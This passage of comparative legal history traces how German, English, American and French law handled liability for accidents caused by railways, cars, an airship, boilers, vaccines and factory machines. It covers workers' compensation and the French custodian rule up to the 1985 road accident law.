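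Heavy industry resisted extending strict liability to other dangerous businesses. The 1871 Act made the businesses it listed liable only for the fault of their managers and other representatives. This left most industrial accidents unresolved until compulsory accident insurance arrived in 1884.

Germany took longer to legislate for the motor car. Carl Benz invented it in 1886, and by the first official count in 1907 Germany had about 10,000 cars and 15,000 motorcycles. An Act of May 1909 made the operator of a motor vehicle strictly liable for death, injury and damage to property. The operator could avoid liability by proving that the accident was due to an "inevitable event", such as a child suddenly running into the road, and that both operator and driver had taken the greatest care. The motor industry had lobbied for this defence. The Act also capped damages to keep insurance affordable,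 but Germany did not require drivers to have insurance until 1939.

After *Wing*, also decided in 1909, English victims had to prove negligence, so a pedestrian hit by a car was now better off in Germany than in England. But the plaintiff in *Wing* was a passenger, and the German Act did not protect passengers either; they had to rely on their contract with the carrier. Germany extended strict liability to paying passengers on public transport in 1939, and to people who travelled free of charge only in 2002.

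The table compares the railway and motor statutes, in their original form, with the air traffic act that followed.

| Statute | Harm covered | What excused the operator | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian Railway Act, 1838 | Injury and property damage | Victim's fault or an unavoidable outside event | No |
| Imperial Liability Act, 1871 | Death and injury | Victim's fault or an act of God | No |
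| Motor vehicle act, 1909 | Death, injury and property damage outside the vehicle | An event that the greatest care could not prevent | Yes |
| Air traffic act, 1922 | Death, injury and property damage | No excuse in the Act | Yes |

### The airship at Echterdingen

Between the motor vehicle act and the air traffic act, the Reichsgericht had to decide how to treat a dangerous machine that no liability statute covered. On 5 August 1908 engine failure forced a Zeppelin airship to land in a field near Echterdingen, in south-western Germany. Thousands of people came to look. That afternoon a sudden storm tore the airship from its moorings and dragged it some 1,200 metres before it exploded. The anchor chain hit a spectator, who sued the airship's owner.

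The spectator lost in all three courts. In the final judgment, *RGZ 78, 171* (1912), the Reichsgericht held that the railway and motor vehicle statutes were exceptions and could not apply to aircraft. It also rejected the older view, which the Munich judges had relied on in 1861, that a dangerous undertaking is itself a fault. The spectator therefore had to prove negligence.

The court required the owner to take exceptional care because people had so little experience of landing airships. But it judged the landing by the experience available at the time. Forty men had held the anchor rope and the front cabin, and another thirty, with proper instructions, had controlled the rear. Soldiers and ropes kept spectators back on one side, and soldiers alone on the other, because the ropes had run out. A wider cordon would probably have saved the spectator from injury, but the court found that the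 owner had done everything reasonable, since nobody could have foreseen the second, extraordinarily violent gust.

This reasoning shows a difficulty with fault liability for any new machine. An owner with little experience of the machine must in principle take more care, but can also be expected to foresee fewer of its dangers. The spectator argued that the owner should not have flown at all with so little experience of landings. The judges replied that it would be unjust to demand a ban on flights merely because their dangers could not be entirely eliminated. Strict liability would have offered a middle course by allowing the flight but making the owner pay for the injury.

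Even if the court had applied the 1871 Act by analogy with railways, the claim might still have failed, because the court called the gust an act of God and the Act excused liability in such cases. The air traffic act of 1922, which came fourteen years after the accident and ten years after the judgment, contained no such excuse, so a spectator in the same position could then have recovered damages.

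### Why judges refused to reason by analogy

The drafters of the Civil Code had deliberately left out special rules on strict liability, and political attempts to add them had failed. On the orthodox German view, a judge who extended a railway statute to airships would be overriding that choice. The statutes also differed in their caps and excuses, so a judge who borrowed strict liability would have had to choose which limits to borrow with it. The railway fire decisions of 1904 were easier to reconcile with the code, because the court was replacing a right to an injunction that the owner would otherwise have had.

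Austria shows that courts in a country with a civil code can still extend strict liability. Brüggemeier notes that Austrian courts apply strict liability statutes by analogy, and they have done so for dangerous fumes from a factory. The Austrian code, like the German one, has almost no strict liability provisions of practical use, so the difference lies in how judges understand their role.

German judges were less cautious once a statute existed. The air traffic act required an "accident", but the Reichsgericht in 1938 and the Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest civil court, in 1981 also applied it when low-flying aircraft caused harm on the ground without crashing. A victim's chances therefore depended heavily on whether the legislature had passed a statute for that kind of machine.

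### Stretching fault: the fowl pest case

Where no statute applied, judges could still make fault liability more demanding. They held that anyone who creates or controls a source of danger must take reasonable steps to make it safe, and that greater dangers require greater precautions. The Reichsgericht imposed a duty of this kind in the Echterdingen case when it required exceptional care.

Large firms were also hard to hold liable. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability for an employee's wrongful act by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. In the twentieth century the courts developed a separate duty on the business itself to organise its work properly. But a victim who had never been inside the factory still had trouble proving that the business had organised its work badly.

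The Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *BGHZ 51, 91* (1968), known as the fowl pest case. In November 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest, a viral disease. Within days the disease broke out, and more than 4,000 chickens died. Other farms that used the same batch also had outbreaks. Public laboratories found bacteria and live virus in some of the bottles. An expert thought the bacteria had probably got in when workers poured the vaccine into large bottles by hand, and that they might have reactivated the virus.

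The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, because the vet had bought the vaccine. The lower court had let the farmer take over the vet's contractual claim, but the Federal Court refused to allow this. Every manufacturer knows its goods will reach strangers, and the lower court's reasoning would have given all of them rights under contracts they had never made. The Federal Court also refused to treat a brand name or an advertisement as a legal promise of safety. Some scholars wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable for defective products, but the judges said only the legislature could make that change.

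They then shifted the burden of proving fault. The claimant must show that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that it was not at fault. The court explained that an outsider cannot reconstruct what went wrong in a large business with many departments and complicated technical processes. The manufacturer organises those processes and is better able to explain them, so it should bear the risk that what went wrong cannot be explained. The Civil Code already contained a similar rule for collapsing buildings, which requires the possessor to prove that they took proper care.

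The vaccine manufacturer could not meet this burden. Its own expert called filling by hand an "older method" that was tolerable but needed improvement, and pointed out that the steriliser had no temperature and pressure gauge. The expert still considered the company's methods adequate, but the judges disagreed because the improvements would not have been excessively difficult or expensive and might have prevented the contamination. A public institute had inspected the batch and released it for use, but this did not help the company's case.

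English farmers whose crops were burnt had needed this kind of rule. Under it, uncertainty about the manufacturer's precautions counts against the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has a reason to test its methods and keep records of them.

Even after this reversal, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have foreseen the defect from the scientific knowledge of the time, which is most likely to be true of a new product. The claimant also has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The farmer could do so because laboratories had tested bottles from the same batch, but there may be no such evidence for other products. The court did not decide whether the rule applied to small family businesses. The legislature made manufacturers strictly liable only after a European directive of 1985 required it.

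### Predictability and its price

The German method had advantages. The owner of a new machine could check for a statute to find out whether strict liability applied, and an insurer could price a liability with a known cap. Brüggemeier credits the 1871 Act with helping to create the German liability insurance industry. Insurance made stricter liability easier to justify, because firms could spread the cost of accidents.

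Refusing analogies adds less predictability than it seems to, though, because it settles only whether liability is strict. Under fault liability, the airship's owner waited three and a half years to learn whether seventy men and a partly roped cordon were adequate precautions. Judges who would not extend a statute also created new duties of care, and a firm might learn what these required only after an accident. The statutes themselves draw some arbitrary lines. The Environmental Liability Act of 1990 makes pig-fattening farms strictly liable for pollution only if they have at least 1,700 pigs.

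This certainty left victims without strict liability until the legislature acted. Cars were on German roads for over twenty years before the 1909 Act. The legislature never passed a separate statute for steamships, because it thought it enough that shipowners were liable for the faults of their crews. Ernst argues that the exact liability rule came to matter less for road accidents, because they were so common that insurers in different countries developed similar routines for settling huge numbers of claims. Insurers had no such routines for claims like that of the spectator at Echterdingen.

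If the Civil Code had a general rule on dangerous activities, judges could apply strict liability to a machine before the legislature had considered that machine. German scholars have repeatedly proposed such a rule since the 1960s, and opponents object that "dangerous" is too vague a test. The legislature has never adopted one and has instead continued to add statutes for particular risks, including nuclear power and genetic engineering. The *Liability Act 1978*, which replaced the Act of 1871, covers railways, cableways and energy installations.

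## Factory machines: courts that blocked claims and the statutes that replaced them

The spectator at Echterdingen could at least sue the airship's owner for negligence, but English and American judges often denied injured workers even that claim. Employers are normally liable for the wrongs their employees do at work. If a railway's switchman carelessly derailed a train, a passer-by who lost a hand could therefore sue the railway, but the engine driver could not sue for the same injury. Judges, not legislatures, made this exception between the 1830s and the 1850s, while steam power was spreading through mills, mines and railways.

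### The butcher's van and the railway switch

The first known decision in an employee's claim against an employer over a workplace injury involved a butcher's wagon, not a steam engine. *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence* (Stein, 2003) reconstructs the journey from local newspapers. In May 1835 Charles Priestley, who worked for a butcher named Thomas Fowler, set out with a wagonload of mutton. The driver protested that the load was dangerous, and Fowler called him a "damned fool". Near Peterborough the front axle gave way, and about four hundredweight of meat fell on Priestley and broke his thigh. He lay at an inn for nineteen weeks, and his care cost £50. A jury awarded him £100.

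In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger found no precedent for such a claim, so he considered the consequences of allowing it. He said liability would "carry us to an alarming extent". A master would have to pay a servant whom the chambermaid had put in a damp bed, or one who fell ill because the cook had not cleaned the copper pans. Abinger added that Priestley probably knew better than Fowler whether the van was overloaded and could have refused to go. He also thought the prospect of damages would make servants less watchful.

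Most of Abinger's examples concern the carelessness of other servants or suppliers, but Priestley had complained about Fowler's own conduct. Stein therefore reads the case as a failed attempt to establish that employers owe their employees a duty of care. On this reading, the rule about fellow employees entered English law only in 1850, in *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway*.

American judges acted sooner. Nicholas Farwell drove trains in Massachusetts for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 a switch in the wrong position threw his engine off the track, and a wheel crushed his right hand. The court assumed that a switchman had been careless. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Shaw cited *Priestley* and held that the railway owed Farwell nothing. Shaw reasoned that a worker's rights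 against an employer depend on their contract, and that a worker who takes a job accepts its ordinary risks, including careless colleagues, for a wage set accordingly. He added that workers can watch one another, report carelessness and leave if the employer does nothing.

Farwell's lawyers objected that people in different departments, far apart, cannot watch one another. Shaw answered that no court could draw a workable line between departments. He noted that two blacksmiths a few feet apart may work independently, while ropemakers hundreds of feet apart may work on the same rope. His point about drawing lines is fair, but it does not explain how an engine driver could have supervised a switchman down the track. Shaw himself said that carriers must answer for their passengers' safety because a risk should fall on whoever can best guard against it. By that test, the railway was a better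 candidate than Farwell to bear the risk, because it appointed the switchman and could dismiss him.

Historians disagree about whether these judges took away an existing right or refused to create a new one. Either way, workers were losing other kinds of support. English masters had traditionally owed household servants board and wages until the end of their term, even if the servants fell ill or had an accident, but industrial employers hired workers by the day or the task. In 1834 Parliament also restricted poor relief to people who would enter a workhouse.

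### Three defences

By the middle of the century, a worker who could prove an employer was negligent still had to overcome three defences, which critics later called the "unholy trinity".

Under common employment, which Americans call the fellow-servant rule, an employer was not liable if another employee's carelessness had caused the injury. Large firms act almost entirely through employees, so this rule covered a great many accidents. Under assumption of risk, a worker could not recover for injuries from a danger normal to the job, or from an unusual one the worker had known about and accepted. Contributory negligence, as under Prussia's Railway Act, completely barred claims by workers whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury, even if the employer had been far more careless.

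Some economists have defended these rules as efficient, arguing that contributory negligence gave workers a reason to take care and the fellow-servant rule gave them a reason to report dangerous colleagues. On this view, assumption of risk did no harm if workers in dangerous jobs earned more and spent the difference on insurance. But few workers bought accident insurance. Only about a tenth of American working-class households surveyed from 1917 to 1919 had a policy, and insurers found it hard to tell which individuals were bad risks.

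Most claims never reached a court, so the defences mattered mainly through their effect on settlements. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes the files of Stonega, a Virginia coal company, from 1916 to 1918. Among workers with non-fatal injuries, the company paid all 52 in cases where its lawyers thought it might be liable, but paid nothing to many of the 80 in cases where they thought it was not.

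Workers faced other obstacles besides the three defences. A final judgment could take four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the defendant. Suing was also expensive. In 1840 a wealthy philanthropist, Lord Ashley, paid for the lawsuit of Elizabeth Cottrell, a mill girl whose dress had caught on an unfenced shaft. The mill owner conceded £100 in damages and, by Stein's account, £600 in costs. Many accidents also involved no fault that a court could have found. Abolishing the defences would have helped some workers, but not those whose employers had taken reasonable care.

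### Exploding boilers

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch. Manufacturers later adopted more economical but more dangerous boilers that worked at over 30. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes attendants who put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and a boy of 12 in sole charge of boilers below four storeys of workers. Recorded deaths from boiler explosions rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s. Between 1865 and 1882, explosions killed more than 1,000 people in Britain.

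Liability put little pressure on boiler owners. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An Act of 1846 allowed families of people killed by negligence to sue, but an engineer told the same committee in 1871 that he knew of no such claim against a steam user. Coroners' juries, which rarely understood boilers, nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death.

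The engineer William Fairbairn proposed private inspection instead. The association he founded in Manchester in 1855 charged members thirty shillings a year for each boiler and employed inspectors to examine it. One of Fairbairn's aims was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association at first refused to offer insurance because it thought insurance would make owners careless. But owners wanted cover, and commercial insurers began to offer it together with inspection. In 1864 the association had to guarantee the boilers it had inspected.

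These inspections probably prevented some explosions, since the inspecting companies had good safety records, but Bartrip concludes that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions". Fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection in 1870, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000, and their owners may have been the more careful ones. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy, and some of these boilers stayed in use and later exploded. Many owners took out a nominal policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer did not always inspect. If owners had routinely paid for deaths and injuries, and insured against those claims, insurers would have had much more to lose.

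To make liability effective, the committee of 1871 proposed requiring the owner of a burst boiler to prove that the cause was beyond the owner's control, and abolishing the doctrine of common employment. Bills based on its report failed in Britain in 1871 and 1872. German judges shifted the burden of proof in a similar way for defective products in the fowl pest case of 1968.

Parliament finally passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, after an explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed sixteen people. The Act required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to investigate them. It did not require inspections or qualified attendants, and it gave victims no new right to compensation. Trade unions supported it partly because an official finding of neglect would help workers sue.

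Deaths averaged 51 a year from 1878 to 1881 and 31 a year from 1882 to 1885. The Act explains little of this fall, because the number of explosions dropped only from about 43 a year to 39, and deaths had been falling since about 1870. Bartrip thinks that better boilers may explain the decline, especially the replacement of wrought iron with mild steel from 1865. Inspection, better-trained staff and a liability statute of 1880 may also have contributed.

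### Compensation at a fixed rate

The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 restricted the doctrine of common employment in Britain but did not abolish it. By then governments were considering a different solution, in which injured workers would receive a fixed share of their wages whether or not anyone was at fault. Germany introduced this in 1884. France passed its Act in 1898, two years after judges made injured workers' claims easier in *Teffaine*, a case about an exploding engine on a tug. The table compares three European laws with New Jersey's, an early American example.

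| Law | Rate of compensation | Who paid | Could the worker still sue the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1884 | Two-thirds of wages for total incapacity, after 13 weeks of sickness insurance | Compulsory associations of employers | Only for deliberate harm |
| Britain, 1897 | Half of wages, up to £1 a week | The employer | Yes, as an alternative |
| France, 1898 | Two-thirds of wages for permanent total incapacity, half for temporary incapacity | The employer | Generally no |
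| New Jersey, 1911 | 45 per cent of wages to a widow with two children, for 300 weeks | The employer | No, if both sides had accepted the scheme |

These schemes are a form of strict liability with a cap on damages. Workers gave up the chance of full damages in exchange for a smaller payment that was almost certain.

### *Ives v South Buffalo Railway*

According to Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, New York passed the first modern American workers' compensation law in 1910. It was compulsory for certain dangerous trades. Earl Ives, a railway switchman, claimed under it after an accident that was nobody's fault, and the railway challenged the law. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, struck it down on 24 March 1911. The judges acknowledged the economic arguments for the law, but held that forcing an employer who had done nothing wrong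 to pay an injured worker took the employer's property without due process, in violation of the state and federal constitutions.

This turned fault liability from a rule judges had developed into one a legislature could not change. It was a weak reading of history, since the common law had long made carriers and innkeepers pay for customers' lost goods without proof of fault, as Shaw had pointed out in *Farwell*.

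The day after the ruling, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 people. New York's voters amended the state constitution in 1913 to permit compulsory compensation, and a new law took effect in 1914. Many other states avoided the constitutional problem by making their schemes optional. An employer who refused to join lost some or all of the three defences if a worker sued. In 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's new law in *New York Central Railroad v White*. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to keep common-law rules unchanged, and that the law gave each side something in return for what it took away.

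Forty-three states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Many employers supported it, partly because lawsuits had started to threaten them. Fishback and Kantor explain in *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* that legislatures and courts had begun to restrict employers' legal defences, which made the cost of accidents harder to predict. Workers and insurers also expected to gain from the change.

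### One death under the old and new rules

Suppose a machine kills a worker who earned $14.83 a week, the American average in 1911, or about $740 a year. The worker leaves a spouse and two children. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculate what the family would have received under New Jersey's new law. The law paid 45 per cent of the wage, or $6.67 a week, for 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. At 5 per cent interest, this was worth about $1,840 at the time of the death.

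The same economists combine surveys from several other states to estimate what families received under the old rules. About 43 per cent received nothing from the employer. The average payment across all families, including those that received nothing, was 56 per cent of a year's earnings, which would be about $410 for this family.

| | Negligence and the three defences | New Jersey's law of 1911 |
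|---|---|---|
| What the family had to show | The employer was negligent and no defence applied | The death arose out of and in the course of the work |
| Families that received nothing | About 43% | 3% in Ohio and 9% in Connecticut, under similar laws |
| Average value of the payment | About $410 | About $1,840 |
| Lawyer's share, where the family hired one | 20% to 50% | Usually much less |

In principle, the old law offered more to a family with a strong case. A dead worker's lost wages were worth ten to twenty times a year's pay, at least $7,400 here. A one-in-four chance of winning that much would have been worth about as much as the new payment. But awards that large were very rare. In three of the four surveys that reported the full range of payments, fewer than 1 per cent of families received more than four years' earnings.

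Workers paid for part of this improvement through lower wages. After the new laws, hourly pay in coal mining fell by $1.72 for every extra dollar of expected benefits, enough to cover the employer's insurance premium. Pay in the lumber industry fell by about a dollar, while pay in the unionised building trades did not fall measurably. Shaw was partly right that wages reflect the risk of injury, but higher wages had not given workers adequate insurance. Fishback and Kantor found that households saved less once compensation was available, which suggests that households had been saving because they could not buy the insurance they wanted.

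### Did workplaces become safer?

Compensation gave employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents. On the figures above, the average cost of a death to the employer rose from $410 to $1,840. A guard that reduced a worker's yearly risk of death by one in a thousand would have saved the employer 41 cents a year under the old rules and $1.84 under the new ones. A guard that cost a dollar a year would have become worth buying, but one that cost three dollars would not, even though it could be expected to save at least $7.40 in wages. An insured employer had this incentive only if the insurer charged dangerous firms more, which insurers did to some extent.

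But workers had less to lose from an accident and might take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Abinger had predicted this in 1837.

The evidence differs by industry. In 1976 Chelius studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. After controlling for each state's safety regulations, Chelius found that death rates fell where states adopted workers' compensation. Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 and got the same result with Chelius's method, but with other statistical models the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance.

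Fishback studied coal mining in 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28 per cent higher death rate, after allowing for mining regulations, the price of coal, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days worked. Buffum's separate study of coal found a 19 per cent increase. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but deaths are much harder to conceal than injuries.

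Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents cheaply. Many miners were paid by the ton and worked in separate rooms far underground. A miner lost money when he stopped to prop up the roof, and an employer could not check every room often enough to make sure the roofs were propped. In a factory, a foreman could see dozens of workers at once, and the employer could put guards on blades and gears. The reasoning in *Farwell* therefore fit coal mines better than factories or railways. Buffum found that accidents on the railways, the industry in *Farwell*, fell after a federal law restricted employers' defences.

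Fishback and Kantor add that the miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher earnings. Their conclusion holds only if the miners judged the risk of a roof fall correctly.

Later research on deaths is more favourable to compensation. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Viscusi and Moore (1989) used a 1982 household survey and official data on workplace deaths to estimate that fatality rates would rise by more than 20 per cent without workers' compensation. Every state had a scheme by then, so they extrapolated this figure from differences in benefits. But most modern studies find that higher benefits increase non-fatal injuries, or at least reports of them. Moral hazard is probably stronger for non-fatal injuries, because a worker can exaggerate a sprain but gains nothing from a payment after death.

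Jobs were also becoming safer for reasons other than compensation law. Econlib's *Job Safety* reports that deaths at work in the United States fell from 37 to 18 per 100,000 workers between 1933 and 1970, and attributes the decline to rising incomes, which led workers to demand safer jobs. *Asymmetric Effects on Fatality Rates of Changes in Workers' Compensation Laws* (Gentry and Viscusi, 2019) found that fatality rates fell significantly when states made compensation more generous, but did not rise significantly when states made it less generous. One possible reason is that employers keep guards and safety procedures once they have paid for them.

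## France: one sentence of the Civil Code becomes a law of machines

French workers injured by machines faced the same obstacle as English and American ones, because the Civil Code of 1804 normally required them to prove that somebody was at fault. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, made their claims much easier in 1896, two years before Parliament gave them automatic compensation. It relied on the first paragraph of article 1384, which became article 1242 in 2016. As translated in *Background Notes on the Blieck Case*, the paragraph makes people liable for damage caused by their own acts and by the acts of persons for whom they are responsible "or of things that one has under one's guard".

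The drafters meant these last words to introduce the specific cases that follow, not to set a rule. In those cases, parents answer for their children, employers for their employees and teachers for their pupils. Article 1385 covers animals, and article 1386 covers buildings that collapse because of poor maintenance or faulty construction. *Custodian's Liability* (Wagner 2012) describes the phrase about things as a mere reference to those two articles. Steam engines are not on the list, so their victims had to prove fault under the general rule in article 1382. According to *La responsabilité du fait des choses inanimées en droit français* (Piret 1958), neither courts nor scholars gave the phrase any effect of its own for 65 years.

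### An exploding boiler and an exploding tug

The first court to do so sat in Belgium, which had kept the French code. A boiler explosion had killed or injured many workers, and a Brussels prosecutor named Faider argued that the employer should be presumed at fault because it had the boiler under its guard. The court agreed in May 1871. It reasoned that an owner has the right and the duty to supervise a thing, so it is natural to presume fault when the thing does harm. The appeal court also held the employer liable, but it avoided the new reading and looked for specific acts of carelessness, which by Piret's account took great effort. Belgium's Cour de cassation rejected the new reading in 1889.

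The French case began when a badly welded pipe caused the engine of a steam tug to explode, killing a mechanic named Teffaine. Feldman recounts the litigation in *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine*. Teffaine's widow sued the tug's owners, who brought in the engine's manufacturer. The first court dismissed her claim because she could not show that the owners were at fault. The Paris Court of Appeal held the owners liable and ordered the manufacturer to reimburse them. The Ministry of Justice wanted the Cour de cassation to reverse this decision because of how widely its reasoning might apply.

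On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation held that article 1384 itself made the owners liable. It presumed that the custodian (*gardien*), the person who has a thing under their guard, is at fault when it causes harm. Vergès (2014), in *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law*, sees the ruling as a break with the principle of fault but also as a continuation, since its authority came from a forgotten paragraph of the code.

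The judges also had a model in the code's rule on animals. In *Montagnier v. Leydon* (1885), a mule knocked flints off the top of a wall and caused damage to Montagnier. The Cour de cassation held that the mule's owner could not escape liability by showing that he had been careful. Until *Teffaine*, French law was less strict with the owners of steam engines.

Two legal scholars, Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand, wanted to drop the requirement of fault for accidents caused by things. They argued in 1897 that whoever profits from using a thing, and creates a risk by using it, should pay for the harm. Their argument became known as the theory of risk. Bramwell had reasoned similarly about locomotives. The Cour de cassation never adopted the theory, although it eventually reached many of the same results.

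For three decades after *Teffaine* the rule remained weaker than Saleilles and Josserand wanted. A custodian could still rebut the presumption by proving they had taken care. Lawyers disputed whether the article covered a machine someone was operating, like a moving car, or only a thing that did harm by itself, such as an exploding boiler. Some wanted to limit the article to defective things. In 1927 the Cour de cassation limited it to things that need guarding because they are dangerous to others.

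Parliament also narrowed the rule under pressure from fire insurers. A law of 7 November 1922 requires victims of a fire that started in someone's building or belongings to prove that person's fault (Criminocorpus, *Le code civil*, 2024). The British Parliament had moved in the opposite direction with the Railway Fires Act of 1905.

### A girl hit by a lorry

On 22 April 1925 a lorry knocked down and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. The appeal court refused to apply article 1384. It reasoned that a person controls a moving lorry, so the accident was the driver's act and not the lorry's unless the lorry was defective. She therefore had to prove that the driver was at fault.

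The Cour de cassation overturned this decision on 13 February 1930, with its chambers sitting together. It held that the article does not distinguish between things that a human hand operates and things that act by themselves. The thing does not need to be defective, because the article attaches liability to the custody of the thing and not to the thing itself. The custodian can escape liability only by proving *force majeure* (an event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented) or another outside cause for which they are not responsible. It is not enough to prove that they took every care or that the cause of the accident is unknown.

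The judges now called this a "presumption of liability", having earlier called it a presumption of fault. Because proof of care could not rebut it, the presumption amounted to strict liability. The court still justified it by fault, reasoning that a custodian has a duty never to let the thing escape control. In 1947 it refused to apply the presumption to an insane person, who could not be at fault. That justification was very weak by 1984, when the Cour de cassation decided *Gabillet v. Noye*. A child with a stick in his hand fell from a makeshift see-saw and put out a friend's eye. The court held the child liable as the stick's custodian, without asking whether he could understand the consequences of what he did.

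*Jand'heur*, decided 34 years after *Teffaine*, formally settled only one dispute, but courts applied it to almost everything. Piret's list includes cliffs, locomotives, handcarts, shotguns, footballs, golf clubs, soda siphons and medical needles. Victims no longer had to wait, as the spectator at Echterdingen would have had to, for Parliament to pass a statute about the thing that had injured them.

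For road accidents, the ruling put France ahead of England but 21 years behind Germany. The French rule was tougher than the German one because it did not cap damages and made it harder for a careful driver to escape liability.

### Who is the custodian?

Courts could at first assume that a thing's owner was its custodian. A doctor named Franck lent a car to his minor son, who left it parked in the street. A thief took the car, ran over and killed someone, and was never found. The victim's family sued Franck.

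In 1936 one chamber of the Cour de cassation held that the owner of a stolen car keeps legal custody of it. The appeal court at Besançon reheard the case and refused to follow this ruling. The case went back to the Cour de cassation, whose combined chambers sided with Besançon on 2 December 1941. They held that the owner, Franck, had lost the "use, direction and control" of the car and was therefore no longer its custodian.

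These three words have defined custody ever since, making it a question of fact in which ownership counts only as evidence. Under this definition, the victim's family received nothing. A commentary on the case, mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Cbres Réunies, 2 décembre 1941, Franck*, reports that this is why the tort scholar Geneviève Viney sees advantages in tying custody more closely to ownership.

Under the court's test, an employer remains custodian of a lorry driven by an employee, because the employee uses it on the employer's behalf. A driver who borrows the lorry for a private trip takes over custody, but an owner who lets a friend drive and sits in the passenger seat generally remains custodian. The court avoided a test of physical control, which would have made employed drivers the custodians of their employers' lorries, and such drivers often could not pay damages. The theory of risk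 would have made whoever profits from the thing its custodian.

The test is hardest to apply when the person using a thing cannot see what is wrong with it. In two cases from the 1950s, containers of compressed gas exploded while a transport company was unloading them. The Cour de cassation held that the company had not become custodian merely by holding the containers. Lower courts had to ask whether the company had the power to check and control all the containers' parts. If it did not, the owner who had handed them over remained custodian.

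Lawyers came to distinguish custody of a thing's structure from custody of its use, a distinction that may matter for software too. More than eighty years after *Franck*, France's highest court still had to decide who was the custodian of a tractor that its owner had taken to a mechanic (Cour de cassation, 2022). At the mechanic's request, the owner turned the ignition key while standing beside the tractor. The tractor was still in gear and its safety system had failed, so it started, moved forward and ran over the mechanic. The owner had to pay as custodian of the tractor's structure, because nothing proved that he had warned the mechanic about the safety system.

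### What counts as the act of a thing?

The article requires the damage to come from the "act" of the thing, and French courts considered this requirement met if the thing had played a part in the accident. A cyclist who ran into a parked car could rely on the article. In 1940 the Cour de cassation applied it to a motorist who had suddenly cut across the path of a cyclist, who fell and died although the car never touched him.

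Custodians could argue in their defence that the thing had played a purely passive role. This usually meant proving that something else had caused the accident. Piret noted in 1958 that courts had begun to accept this defence more readily, so a court might have decided the same case differently ten years earlier.

Collisions raised another problem, because each driver is the custodian of one vehicle and so is presumed liable for the harm it causes. In 1933 the court held that the two presumptions do not cancel out. After a crash between a car and a bicycle, the motorist was presumed liable for the cyclist's injuries and the cyclist for the damage to the car.

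The judges also created exceptions that are not in the text. Paying passengers had to sue under their contract, and from 1928 passengers who travelled free had to prove the driver's fault, supposedly because they had accepted the risk. In a case decided in 1956, a man was driving his lover in search of a hotel when a clumsy manoeuvre killed her. Her husband and child could use article 1384 only if the trip had not been free. The court held that it was free, since the driver had gained no money from it.

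### *Desmares* and the law of 1985

After *Jand'heur*, insurers still had one defence, the victim's carelessness, which they used constantly to get damages reduced. Tunc, in *Loi Badinter*, objects that this meant courts judged the wrong person's conduct. Drivers had to carry liability insurance from 1958, so a reckless driver paid no damages personally, while a pedestrian could lose all compensation through a moment's inattention. Tunc had campaigned for decades to replace liability for road accidents with automatic compensation. A government committee began to prepare such a reform in 1964, but lawyers and insurers defeated it.

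Robert Badinter, who became Minister of Justice in 1981, appointed another commission, with Tunc among its members. By then insurers had concluded that automatic compensation would cut their administrative costs. Practising lawyers remained hostile, and they had a lot of work to lose, because victims were filing about 250 road accident cases a day.

The commission reported in the spring of 1982, and that July the Cour de cassation abolished the insurers' defence on its own authority in *Desmares v. Charles* (1982). A car had hit Mr and Mrs Charles at nightfall as they crossed a busy four-lane avenue. According to the full French judgment (Cour de cassation, 1982), the driver's lawyers pointed to bloodstains about five metres beyond the pedestrian crossing and said that the couple had stepped out without checking for traffic while a car in the next lane hid them from view. The court found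 it unnecessary to decide whether the couple had been careless. It held that a victim's conduct does not reduce the custodian's liability unless the custodian could neither foresee nor avoid that conduct. A driver can expect pedestrians on a well-lit avenue at rush hour.

The decision made the front pages of most national newspapers, which Tunc says was a first for a French court ruling. Oddly, it made a blameless custodian sued under article 1384 pay in full, even though a custodian sued for proven carelessness under article 1382 could still have the damages reduced for the victim's carelessness. Many lower courts refused to follow the ruling, and the courts of appeal were evenly split when Parliament acted.

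The reform was under way before *Desmares*, since the commission had already reported. The ruling made the existing law untenable, because the value of an everyday claim now depended on which court of appeal heard it. The court seems to have meant the ruling partly as a provocation. In April 1987, once the statute was in force, the court went back to reducing damages for careless victims in accidents that the statute did not cover.

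Parliament passed the law of 5 July 1985 unanimously, 55 years after *Jand'heur*. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers injured in an accident involving a motor vehicle receive full compensation for their injuries even if they were careless. They lose it only if their own "inexcusable" fault was the sole cause of the accident. Victims who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled are compensated even then, though no victim can claim for deliberately self-inflicted harm. *Force majeure* is no longer a defence. The insurer must make the victim a reasonable offer within a reasonable time.

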